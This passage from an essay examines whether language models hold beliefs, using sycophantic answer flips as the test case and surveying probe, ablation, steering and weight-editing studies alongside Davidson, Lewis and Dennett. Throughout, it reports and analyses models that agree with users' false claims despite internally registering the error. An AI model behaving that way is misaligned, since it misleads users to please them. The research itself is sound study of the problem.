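Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief, because a model might merely accept a claim, treating it as true for some purpose whether or not it believes it. A barrister, for example, may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial. Accepted claims can guide what a system does, cover many subjects and fit together fairly well. Philosophers usually tell acceptance from belief by varying the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede think that existing probes are far too coarse to detect this difference, or to detect beliefs that a mind keeps in separate fragments.

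Friedman and Duede want researchers to observe what models do in many kinds of conversation before looking for the mechanisms responsible. They draw a parallel with a 2017 criticism of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Researchers had to see birds flying before they could ask what feathers contributed.

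Representationalists can best reply by accepting most of this as advice about method. Behaviour may be indispensable for finding out which state plays the role of belief, but it doesn't follow that the belief consists in the behaviour. Doctors first recognised many infections by their symptoms, and could later find the same infections in people without symptoms. Similarly, once researchers have identified the state that normally guides a model's answers and plans about the capital, they may find it still at work in a conversation where the model says something else.

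Representationalists can also take readings in the varied conditions that Friedman and Duede recommend. An experimenter could make a mistake more serious, or replace the user's assertion with real evidence, and see whether the same internal state changes each time. Readings might also distinguish cases that are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. A model that accepts for the conversation that Australia's capital is Sydney, while believing it is Canberra, should contain both representations in different roles. If the model has changed its mind, only the Sydney representation should play the role of belief. Friedman and Duede do not reject such work, and they largely set aside the question of whether models have mental states. Their argument counts against training a probe on labelled sentences and calling whatever it reads a belief, but much less against the representational account itself.

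But the reply works best when the behaviour identifies a single state. If one state guides the model's answers and another guides its bookings, the behaviour identifies both. A representationalist must then explain why one role matters more to belief than the other, or conclude that the model believes both that the capital is Canberra and that it is Sydney.

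## Measurements inside models before and after a flip

If one state guides a model's answers and another guides its hotel bookings, we can't tell from behaviour alone what either state represents. Researchers have begun to measure what happens inside models when they give in to mistaken users. Almost all of this work uses open models, whose weights anyone can download. In some studies the original representation seems to survive, in others it changes with the conversation, and in others no single signal represents what the model believes. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the methods can measure.

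### How a probe works

A language model computes in a series of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer updates these numbers by adding to them. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the very small models that often gave up correct answers, has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per position. A truth probe converts the list at one layer and one position into a single number. Training a probe takes five steps.

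1. Collect statements that are definitely true or definitely false, in roughly equal numbers.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the numbers at the chosen layer and position.
3. Find weights that separate the true statements from the false ones. The usual formula is reading = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *h* is the saved list, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
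4. Test the formula on statements that played no part in step 3.
5. Freeze the weights and take readings in new conversations.

The weights define a direction in a 1,536-dimensional space, and the reading depends on how far along that direction the model's state lies. Subtracting the average state of one group from that of the other is a quicker way to find a direction.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. A probe with more weights than examples can separate almost any set of examples, even if the labels are random. Aamir and Bin Adil ran into this problem when they looked for a direction that would show, just before Qwen2.5-1.5B replied to pushback, whether it would give up a correct answer. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen reply that kept the answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a pilot with 52 replies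 to 13 questions, the direction's AUROC was 0.81 on the replies used to find it, but 0.53 on questions left out of the fitting.

They held out whole questions because several replies to one question share most of their text. They also refitted the direction with shuffled labels to see what score meaningless labels would produce. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to detect whether a conversation contained any pushback. It scored a perfect 1.000, so the procedure could find a direction when one existed.

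### Decodable information and information the model uses

Even a well-tested probe shows only that the model's state carries some information. You can read the time of day from a flagpole's shadow, but moving the shadow won't make it any later. To find out whether a state matters to what the model does, an experimenter has to change the state and watch the output. For example, to remove a direction *d* of length 1 from a state *h*, the experimenter replaces *h* with

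*h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

and lets the model carry on from there.

| Method | What the experimenter does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Reads a property from saved activations | That the state carries the information | That the model uses it, or that the reading means the same thing in a new kind of conversation |
| Logit lens | Converts an intermediate layer's state into word probabilities, as if the model stopped there | Roughly where one answer overtakes another | What causes the change |
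| Ablation | Removes a direction or component | That the behaviour depends on it, if the behaviour changes | That it plays no part, if nothing changes, since the model may have a backup |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the state | That the direction can produce the behaviour | That it normally does so |
| Activation patching | Copies a state from one run of the model into another | That the difference between the states affects the output | What either state represents |
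| Weight editing | Changes the weights before the conversation starts | That the behaviour depends on those weights | What the unedited model represents during a flip |

Steering and ablation can give very different results for the same direction. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that adding the directions for two kinds of sycophancy to neutral states reproduced 98% and 86% of the corresponding shifts in behaviour. Removing such directions from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7%. The model can apparently produce the same behaviour in other ways, so a direction that induces a behaviour isn't necessarily required for it.

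### Truth probes since 2023

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early kinds of truth probe. The first learned from labelled statements. When they trained it on plain statements and tested it on statements containing "not", it did little or no better than guessing. The second needed no labels. It was trained to find a direction on which, of a statement and its negation, one read close to 1 and the other close to 0. Truth has that property, but so do many other things, including whether a sentence contains the word "not". A probe could therefore meet this condition and still be poor at telling truth from falsehood.

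Researchers have since found steadier truth directions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) summarises the evidence that models encode truth in a simple sense, as consistency with most of the training text. The encoding is generally robust for common, simple facts, so the capital of Australia is about as favourable a case as a probe could get. Shifting the encoding also nudges models towards true completions. Negation can still disturb the encoding, and it can pick up quirks of a particular set of statements. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also found that truth directions are sensitive to context, which changes when a model flips its answer.

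### The original representation survives

A model that agrees with a user's false claim may have missed the error, or it may have detected the error and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the second explanation. Pandey studied attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The same small set of heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged the statement in isolation and when a user pressed it to agree.

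This signal seems to reduce sycophancy. When Pandey silenced the heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's rate of sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but its factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. If the heads held the model's only record of what is true, silencing them should have made it worse at factual questions. So the signal that survives may be narrower than a representation of the right answer, more like a detector of false statements.

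*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* also reports that the shared heads are sufficient to produce sycophancy in four models. In Qwen2.5-72B, some layers strengthened error detection while others promoted agreement despite the errors. Because the heads can help produce agreement as well as restrain it, they are hard to treat simply as a store of beliefs.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) gives different evidence that a model's original belief survives a flip. If a model came to represent a user's false claim as true, its activations when agreeing with that claim should resemble those when agreeing with a true one. Instead, the two kinds of agreement occupied distinct regions of the activation space. Steering against sycophancy also affected them very differently. At one strength, sycophantic agreement fell to 33% while agreement with correct factual claims stayed at 78%.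 At double that strength, the figures were 9% and 72%. The model's internal state therefore differs between the two kinds of agreement, though the difference need not be one between true and false.

#### A single weight matrix

Noël, in *Belief Without Justification* (2026), locates sycophancy in the weights. The weights in a layer form large tables of numbers called matrices, and any matrix *M* is a sum of simple parts:

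*M* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in its input (*v*) and writes one pattern to its output (*u*), with a strength σ (a plain number, unrelated to the squeezing function in the probe). Noël studied eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and, in ten of them, traced sycophancy to the strongest part or parts of one matrix. Weakening these parts cut sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs.

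The edit failed only on Mistral-7B-v0.3, where many parts of the matrix contributed to compliance. Noël had predicted this from the relative strengths of the parts, which makes the explanation more credible than one devised after the failure.

A small edit to one matrix that stops a model from deferring doesn't show whether the unedited model still represents Canberra as the capital while it agrees to Sydney. The model could presumably have produced the right answer all along, but that isn't evidence that the belief survived, because the weights encode Canberra whatever the model says. The part that Noël weakened may be precisely what would have replaced one representation with the other. The measure in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël's companion paper, is also a rate of forced choices, which leaves open what the models would infer or do.

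The connections through which sycophancy can be controlled may not be the ones that normally produce it. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), steering lowered a model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. Letting the steering act only through a network of 2,998 connections worked almost as well (39.4), and cutting those connections cancelled its effect (80.0). But a search for the connections that normally produce sycophancy found no small, connected set that both reproduced the computation faithfully and strongly changed the behaviour.

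### The representation moves with the conversation

Much stronger evidence of change comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, balanced sets of yes-or-no questions, attached each possible answer in turn, and trained a probe to tell the factual answers from the others. To see how well the probe separated them later in a conversation, they added up, over all the questions,

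reading for the factual answer − reading for the other answer.

A negative total means that the probe now rates the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

In their first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges the total turned negative. The probe may have learned to detect the answer that the situation called for, which in ordinary conversations is also the true one, so the negative total does not show that the model had come to represent falsehoods as true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples, so that it had to pick out the factual answer even when the game called for the other one.

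The improved probe also gave inverted readings after two longer conversations. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The readings inverted on questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. Gemma's answers changed along with the readings. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

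The general questions serve as a control, because the probe should have misread them too if the whole direction had changed its meaning. In the Canberra case, an experimenter could likewise take a reading for the capital of France in the same conversation. If that reading stayed correct while the one for Australia's capital changed, a general breakdown of the probe would be a poor explanation.

But the readings may have followed the role the model was playing. When Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories that were openly science fiction had much less effect. Replaying a conversation produced by a different model shifted the readings about as much as holding one with Gemma itself. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe these results as role play rather than a change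 in the model's beliefs.

They didn't study ordinary pushback, and they used only a few conversations. They also didn't establish that the representations affected the model's answers, because they read the representations after the answer was in the text. In separate tests, steering in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. An experimenter who altered a "Canberra" state after a flip would therefore have to check that the alteration still meant the same thing as before the flip.

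There is less evidence from exchanges that more closely resemble pushback. Tran describes an experiment by Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger (2026) in which two models worked together on a task, and one model's assertion could shift the other's representation of whether a claim was true.

#### Where a user's opinion takes effect

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the layer at which a user's mistake starts to determine the model's answer. They gave seven open models multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by a remark such as "I believe the right answer is B", in which the suggested answer was always wrong. On average the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. The models hadn't given an earlier answer, so these weren't flips, but the same process might occur in a flip.

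Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to score each option at every layer from 0 (least favoured) to 1 (most favoured). In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten. In later layers, the right answer pulled ahead when the prompt left out the user's opinion, but when the prompt included it, the user's answer pulled ahead and was dominant by about layer 19.

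When the user gave an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer. The results therefore don't support the word "overridden" in the paper's title, which suggests that the model settles on the right answer and then discards it. A flip could be different, because the model has already answered "Canberra" and that answer is still in the transcript.

Wang and colleagues also copied states between conversations with and without the opinion. Copying in the state from the conversation without it cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the last one, where the answer is nearly complete. A swap there confirms that late states affect the answer, as expected, but provides little evidence about where the user's influence begins. They say they chose the layer where the two conversations differed most, but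 elsewhere they report that the difference peaks at around layer 23.

Their most useful result for a theory of belief may be about the user's expertise. A model that treats the user's word as evidence should defer more to an expert, but when Wang and colleagues varied the user's claimed expertise from beginner to authority, no model's rate of agreement changed by more than 4.4 percentage points. Inside Llama, the states for the different levels of expertise were nearly the same. But "I believe" produced 13.6% more agreement on average than "they believe", although an expert's opinion is equally good evidence in the first or third person. So if an opinion does change what these models represent as true, they don't seem to be treating it as evidence.

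### There is no single signal

Tran took four measurements that researchers commonly treat as a model's confidence, all on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The first was the number the model gave when asked how confident it was. The second was likelihood, the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The third was the output of a probe that was trained to predict from the model's internal state whether its first answer was correct, and then frozen. The fourth was P(True), the probability that the model chose "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false. The table shows the average change in each measurement after the user's next message, over 200 trivia questions.

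| Signal | User asks again | User agrees | User objects and states a wrong answer | User objects and states the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Likelihood | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Frozen probe | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0.00 |

When the user only asked again, the model stated less confidence in its answer but gave the words of that answer a higher probability. If all four measures tracked one underlying credence, they should move together.

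When the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's reading rose by 0.38 on average. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right one. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. A truth probe should also show the last two changes. The main evidence for Tran's conclusion is therefore the first change, because repeating a wrong answer should not raise a measure of truth.

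This result depends on which questions the probe was trained on. Tran had trained it on first answers to the same questions it later scored, and the reading for repeated mistakes rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Tran then left the test questions out of the training and tried six models. The reading still rose in Qwen2.5-7B (by 0.32) and Llama-3-8B (by 0.20 when the user asked again and 0.12 when the user agreed). In Qwen2-7B the rise was too small to distinguish from zero. The reading fell in Mistral and Phi-4, and in Qwen2.5-14B it fell when the user asked again but rose when the user agreed. The probe still separated right first answers from wrong ones fairly well in all six models, so a probe that works on first answers can give inconsistent results after the user replies.

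P(True) behaved more like a belief that survives the flip. When the user talked Qwen2.5-7B out of a right answer, P(True) was on average 0.85 lower for the new, wrong answer than for the old one. The model switched to the user's answer but usually gave it a low probability of being true. Tran suggests that P(True) responds mainly to contradiction. But when the user contradicted a wrong answer and supplied the right one, P(True) rose by 0.15 on the answers that the model corrected, so contradiction can't be the whole explanation. P(True) also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well after misleading pushback as before, while the probe got much worse at it. Still, P(True) comes from the model's response to a further question, so a dispositionalist could cite it as evidence as easily as a representationalist could.

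#### Directions for giving way

An experimenter can also leave truth aside and look for a signal that the model is about to give up its answer. In their first study, Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable signal in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. The best scores on held-out questions were 0.58 and 0.55, below the threshold of 0.70 they had set in advance.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) then extended the search to eight models in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568 and faced four kinds of pushback, each in five wordings. To find the direction, they took every question on which a model sometimes flipped and sometimes held firm, and subtracted its average internal state before holding firm from its average state before flipping. Comparing replies to the same question keeps the direction from merely separating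 hard questions from easy ones. They then removed the direction from three of the models and counted flips again.

| Model | AUROC on held-out questions | Change in flip rate after removing the direction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (consistent with zero) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | not tested |
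| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (consistent with zero) |

All three models with at least 7 billion parameters cleared the bar of 0.70, and none of the smaller ones did. The two Qwen models from which the direction was removed show that a direction can predict flips even if most flips still occur without it. In the 1.5B model, the direction beat its shuffled-label threshold, so it carried real information about whether the model would flip, but removing it made no detectable difference. In the 7B model, removing the direction lowered the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. About three-quarters of the flips remained, so the direction is at most one contributor among several.

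Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that a direction matters to behaviour only if it exceeds the threshold by a wide margin, as it did in Qwen2.5-7B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. Three models are too few to establish that. Their comparisons were also always between different kinds of pushback, so the directions may partly reflect the user's wording. In Qwen2.5-7B, more than half the attention heads in the first layer passed a simple test for predicting flips, although that layer has done little processing of the conversation. But a further check that compared replies to the same kind of pushback found broadly similar directions, so wording is unlikely to explain everything.

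In the first study, Llama-3.2-1B seemed to give way much more often to an upset user than to one who only expressed doubt. The difference disappeared in the larger study, which varied the wording.

Noël found a single matrix that controlled sycophancy even in models with about a billion parameters, a size at which Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction. Both results can be right. Noël edited weights and measured choices between fixed options after a user had stated a false belief, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil read activations at one position and studied open-ended answers, mostly after objections that named no alternative. In frontier models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure hardly correlates with susceptibility to the other, so the two may well have no common mechanism.

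### How far small open models stand in for frontier ones

Most of these measurements come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 72 billion. Outside researchers can't take these measurements on a frontier model whose developer keeps the weights private.

Extrapolating from the small models is risky because results already change with size among the models tested. Lampinen and colleagues found that truth representations shifted a lot during a conversation in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, less in the 12-billion version and little in the 4-billion version. Aamir and Bin Adil's first study, on two models of about a billion parameters, showed no sign of what they later found at 7 billion. Results also differ between models of similar size, since removing the direction worked in a 7-billion Qwen and failed in an 8-billion Llama.

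Frontier models may also flip differently. Many of them write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, whereas most of these experiments asked for a short answer or a single letter and read the model's state at one point. If the flip happens halfway through a frontier model's reasoning, a probe that reads the model's state before it starts writing will miss it. Some frontier models also flip so rarely that there would be few flips to measure. Experiments on small open models are useful for developing methods and showing that a mechanism is possible, but they give little reason to expect the same mechanism in Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

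### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies both probes the two rival answers before and after pushback and tests whether the model still uses what the probe reads. An experimenter could do this with a large open model that flips on some questions but not all. The truth probe would have to work on undisputed facts in calm conversations, hostile conversations and role plays. The experimenter would save the conversation just after the model agreed that the capital of Australia was Sydney, and take readings for Canberra, Sydney and a few unmentioned capitals. They would then alter the internal state behind the readings for Canberra and Sydney.

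| Hypothesis | Readings just after the flip | Effect of altering the state |
|---|---|---|
| The original representation survives | Canberra still reads as the true answer | Hotel bookings and distances change, even if the model's agreement with the user doesn't |
| The representation moves with the conversation | Sydney reads as the true answer, and the readings for other capitals stay the same | The answer, the bookings and the distances change together |
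| There is no single signal | Probes fitted at different layers or on different tasks disagree | Each alteration changes some of these outputs and leaves others as they were |

Two comparison conversations would make the readings easier to interpret. In one, the experimenter would write "Sydney" into the model's earlier reply, with no pushback from anyone. If the readings shifted as far as they do after a flip, the probe would be tracking the text of the transcript, and Lampinen and colleagues' replayed scripts make that a serious possibility. In the other, the user would supply convincing evidence that the government had moved to Sydney. If the probe still favoured Canberra, it would be measuring something that doesn't respond to evidence, so a reading that favoured Canberra after pushback alone would be weak evidence that the model still believed that answer.

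The third hypothesis needs the most care, because badly made probes also disagree. Disagreement would support the hypothesis only if each probe still gave correct readings for the undisputed capitals in the same conversation, and if altering the internal state each probe reads measurably changed something the model did.

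## Belief as the best interpretation of behaviour

An interpretationist could accept any of those results about the model's internals without changing their view of what the model believes, as long as its behaviour stayed the same. Interpretationists ascribe desires along with beliefs, which makes flips easier to explain, because a system can have a motive for saying something it doesn't believe. But several combinations of belief and desire may then explain the same reply.

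### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson developed his version of the view by imagining someone who meets a speaker of an unfamiliar language. Suppose the speaker utters a certain sentence whenever it rains. The sentence may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that the sun is out and the speaker is wrong every time. Davidson's interpreter chooses by a principle of charity, assigning meanings that make the speaker mostly right and mostly consistent. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his claim that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes.

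A charitable interpreter can still conclude that a speaker is mistaken. When a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, we conclude that the user is wrong about the capital, not that the user calls Canberra "Sydney", because the second reading would make the user wrong about where the opera house is and much else. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 often began its reply with "You're right" and then kept its answer. A charitable interpreter would treat this "You're right" as a courtesy, since treating it as agreement would make the model contradict itself in many of its replies.

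In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked a similar question: what does a man called Karl believe, want and mean, given all the physical facts about him? Lewis's principle of charity makes more allowance for ignorance than Davidson's. An interpreter should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs we would have if we had had his evidence and upbringing, so a man surrounded by liars may be wrong about a great deal. Lewis also requires the attributed beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what he does.

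For a language model, the evidence is presumably its training text plus the conversation so far. Most text that names Australia's capital names Canberra, and one user's denial is weak evidence against that. Lewis's principle of charity therefore favours ascribing to the model the belief that Canberra is the capital both before and after the flip, so a desire has to explain the apology.

Daniel Dennett argues that we can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics, from its program, or by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules. He calls these the physical, design and intentional stances. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his 1981 claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. This seems to count too many things as believers, since even a lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is and believed that it was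 already there. Dennett replies that we could predict the lectern just as well without ascribing beliefs or desires to it, so ascribing them gains us nothing.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained what makes belief ascriptions true. We could describe a picture of black and white stripes with stray dots exactly by listing every dot, or much more briefly by describing the stripes and tolerating some errors. The stripes are a real pattern because the short description gets most of the picture right. Similarly, "believes that the capital is Canberra" might summarise thousands of a model's replies, with the flips as errors. Adding "and wants to please users who contradict it" makes the description longer but removes many of the errors.

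### Interpretationism for language models

*Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) turns to interpretationism to solve a puzzle about names. Much of a model's text might get its meaning from what people have written, as the output of a printing press does. But a model can invent a name for something new, and no earlier human text fixes what that name refers to. If the model had beliefs and intentions, it could refer to things much as people do.

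According to interpretationism, a model can have beliefs without being conscious or having any particular internal structure. But attributing beliefs to it must explain its behaviour simply and accurately, including how it would behave in many situations that haven't arisen. An interpretation that fits only the recorded conversations may do no more than restate them.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On their definition, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes, a system has certain beliefs and desires just when we can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them. They think such beliefs are real and not merely a useful fiction. Goldstein compares them with tectonic plates, which belong in geology because they help explain the data.

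Chalmers takes no position on that. His quasi-interpretivism applies the same definition to quasi-belief instead, so that people can discuss what a model quasi-believes without first agreeing on a theory of belief. He considers the objection that models are too unstable to interpret at all, and replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, though a model may have none in areas where its behaviour is inconsistent. A model that flips its answer about the capital of Australia would therefore keep most of its quasi-beliefs, but it might have none about that capital.

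Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's statements into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. To Congdon, ELIZA and a language model seem to differ in kind, and we will eventually have to decide whether a model's beliefs are genuine. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues more generally that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems.

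Dennett's answer about the lectern also works for ELIZA. A short list of rules predicts all its replies, including the nonsensical ones, better than a desire to know does. Nobody has a comparably short list for everything a current language model will say, but a rule such as "when the user names another answer, give that answer" may predict its flips. *tools agents and sycophantic things* recommends mixing the design and intentional stances when predicting a model. We might then explain most of what a model does by ascribing beliefs, and explain its flips by the rule. If the rule predicted the flips as well as any ascribed belief did, an interpretationist would have no reason to say that the model believed anything about the capital in those conversations.

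### Adding conditions about the inside

*AI Wellbeing* uses the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. On the pure version, a system has a belief if we can suitably interpret it as having that belief. On the supplemented version, the system must also meet some background condition.

Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment shows why someone might want to add to interpretationism a condition on how behaviour is produced. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up what to say next. It would talk as intelligently as a person, so a pure interpretationist seems bound to grant it beliefs. A condition that excludes such lookup tables would not exclude a language model, whose weights are far too small to store a reply to every possible conversation.

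In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson argued that an exchange of text cannot by itself show what a machine means, because an interpreter needs to see how the machine's words connect with the things around it. A model that only chats does badly by this standard, though one that also books real hotels may do better.

Conditions like these help to decide whether a system has beliefs at all, but not whether this model believes that the capital is Canberra. If the model meets them, the interpreter must go back to its behaviour to settle that. An interpretationist who adds such conditions could also require every ascribed belief to match an internal state that plays the role the interpretation assigns to it. But evidence from inside the model would then be decisive, and the view would be hard to distinguish from a representational account.

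### Three interpretations of a flip

People ask questions because they want to know something and think the other person may be able to tell them. In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) asks what beliefs and desires could be the reasons for a model's replies. There are at least three ways to answer this question about a model that agrees when a user says "Sydney".

On the pleasing interpretation, the model still believes the capital is Canberra but strongly wants to please the user. On the testimony interpretation, the model wants to tell the truth and has changed its mind because of what the user said. The third possibility is that no belief about the capital is worth ascribing, and a rule such as "repeat the last city that a user asserted" explains the model's answers better.

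A little decision theory shows how the pleasing interpretation works. Let *c* be the model's credence in Canberra, with Sydney as the only rival. Naming the right city has a value of *L* for the model, and pleasing the user has a value of *w*. Saying "Canberra" then has an expected value of *cL*, while saying "Sydney" has an expected value of (1 − *c*)*L* + *w*. A rational model agrees to Sydney when

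*w* > (2*c* − 1)*L*.

Suppose that *c* is 0.95 and that *w* and *L* are both 1. The right-hand side is 0.9, so the model gives in and says "Sydney". If being right matters twice as much, so that *L* is 2, the right-hand side rises to 1.8 and the model says "Canberra". On the testimony interpretation, *c* has fallen to, say, 0.20. The right-hand side is now negative however large *L* is, so the model prefers "Sydney" even with no desire to please.

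| New situation | Pleasing interpretation | Testimony interpretation | "Repeat the last city" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake would be very costly | Canberra, once the cost outweighs the desire to please | Sydney, or an attempt to check first | Sydney, whatever the cost |
| A third party with no opinion asks, later in the same conversation | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |
| The user is known to be unreliable | Sydney, about as often as before | Canberra | Sydney, as often as before |
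| The user says that they enjoy being corrected | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney |

One complication for the predictions about high-stakes actions is that higher stakes might make the model think harder and correct itself, which would look like a return to a belief it had held all along. An experimenter could give the model the same opportunity to think at low stakes and see whether it returned to Canberra there too.

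An interpreter can make the pleasing interpretation fit almost any result by adjusting the desire it attributes to the model. If the model names Sydney to a third party, perhaps it wants to please the absent user. If it names Sydney when the stakes are high, perhaps it wants to please people whatever the consequences. Each adjustment may be true, but it makes the interpretation less simple, and it counts in the interpretation's favour only if the adjusted desire predicts something else. For example, a model that wants to please people whatever the consequences should also flatter them when flattery has bad consequences.

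The rule also isn't quite as simple as it looks. In the Canberra profile, the model sometimes gives up its answer after "Are you sure?", even though the user hasn't named another city. The rule needs an extra clause for objections that don't propose another answer, and probably one more for the 25 conversations in 100 in which the model keeps its answer after the user names Sydney.

### How much trust the testimony interpretation requires

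The testimony interpretation is the easiest of the three to check with numbers. Take a slightly milder flip than the one in the Canberra profile, in which the model's credence in Canberra falls from 0.95 to 0.20 after the user says that the capital is Sydney. The odds on Canberra go from 19 to 1 to 1 to 4, so they shrink by a factor of

19 ÷ (1/4) = 76.

Let *r* be the chance that a user who names one of the two cities names the right one. If the capital is Sydney, the user says so with probability *r*. If it is Canberra, the user says "Sydney" with probability 1 − *r*. By Bayes' rule, the remark justifies the change only if

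*r* ÷ (1 − *r*) = 76, which gives *r* = 76/77, or about 98.7%.

The model must therefore treat the user as almost never wrong. For the profile itself, where the factor was 147, the figure is 99.3%.

The calculation assumes that the model's answers reveal its credences, that the model treats the user as equally reliable whichever city is the capital, that the remark is its only new evidence, and that there are only two cities to choose from. If users who are wrong instead spread their mistakes evenly over *k* cities, each wrong answer is rarer and the required reliability falls to 76 ÷ (76 + *k*). With nine equally common wrong answers, that is about 89%. For Australia, however, mistakes are heavily concentrated on Sydney, so the figure for two cities is probably closer.

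Under the same assumptions, a less reliable user should have much less effect.

| Reliability the model assigns to the user | Credence in Canberra after the user says "Sydney" (from 0.95) |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 98.7% | 0.20 |

If a model really trusted users this much, its behaviour elsewhere should show it. On a two-way question where it had no opinion, a user's assertion should raise its credence in the user's answer from 0.5 to 0.987. Contradictory assertions from two users should cancel out. The model should usually keep an answer it held with a credence of 0.999 after one denial, since dividing odds of 999 by 76 leaves a credence of about 0.93.

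The evidence mostly suggests that models do not respond sensibly to testimony. Models often give up firmly held answers as readily as loosely held ones when the user names an alternative, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested deferred almost equally to self-described beginners and authorities. Both results come from small open models, so a frontier model might respond more sensibly.

A more sympathetic version of the testimony interpretation is that users who correct a chatbot often know more than it does about the subject, such as their own files or plans. A model could have learned from such cases to trust corrections in general, even about geography, where users deserve less trust. This version predicts that the model would trust users about as much on geography as on their own files. A model that flipped much more readily about a user's files than about Australia would be showing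 better judgement, but trust would then be a weaker explanation for its flips about Australia.

### What the user's opinion adds

If a model treats the user's opinion as evidence, it should give similar weight to the same opinion from anyone equally well informed. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models for the probability of an outcome in three conditions. The first prompt gave some evidence and no opinion, the second added that a person with a common first name expected the outcome, and the third replaced that person with "I". The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable.

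The measure was the change in log-odds. The table expresses the total change as a multiplier on the odds, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Change in log-odds from no opinion to the user's opinion | Odds multiplied by | Further change when the opinion is the user's, not a third party's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | 3.2 | 1.163 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 1.9 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 1.7 | 0.624 |
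| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 1.3 | 0.201 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 1.2 | 0.069 |

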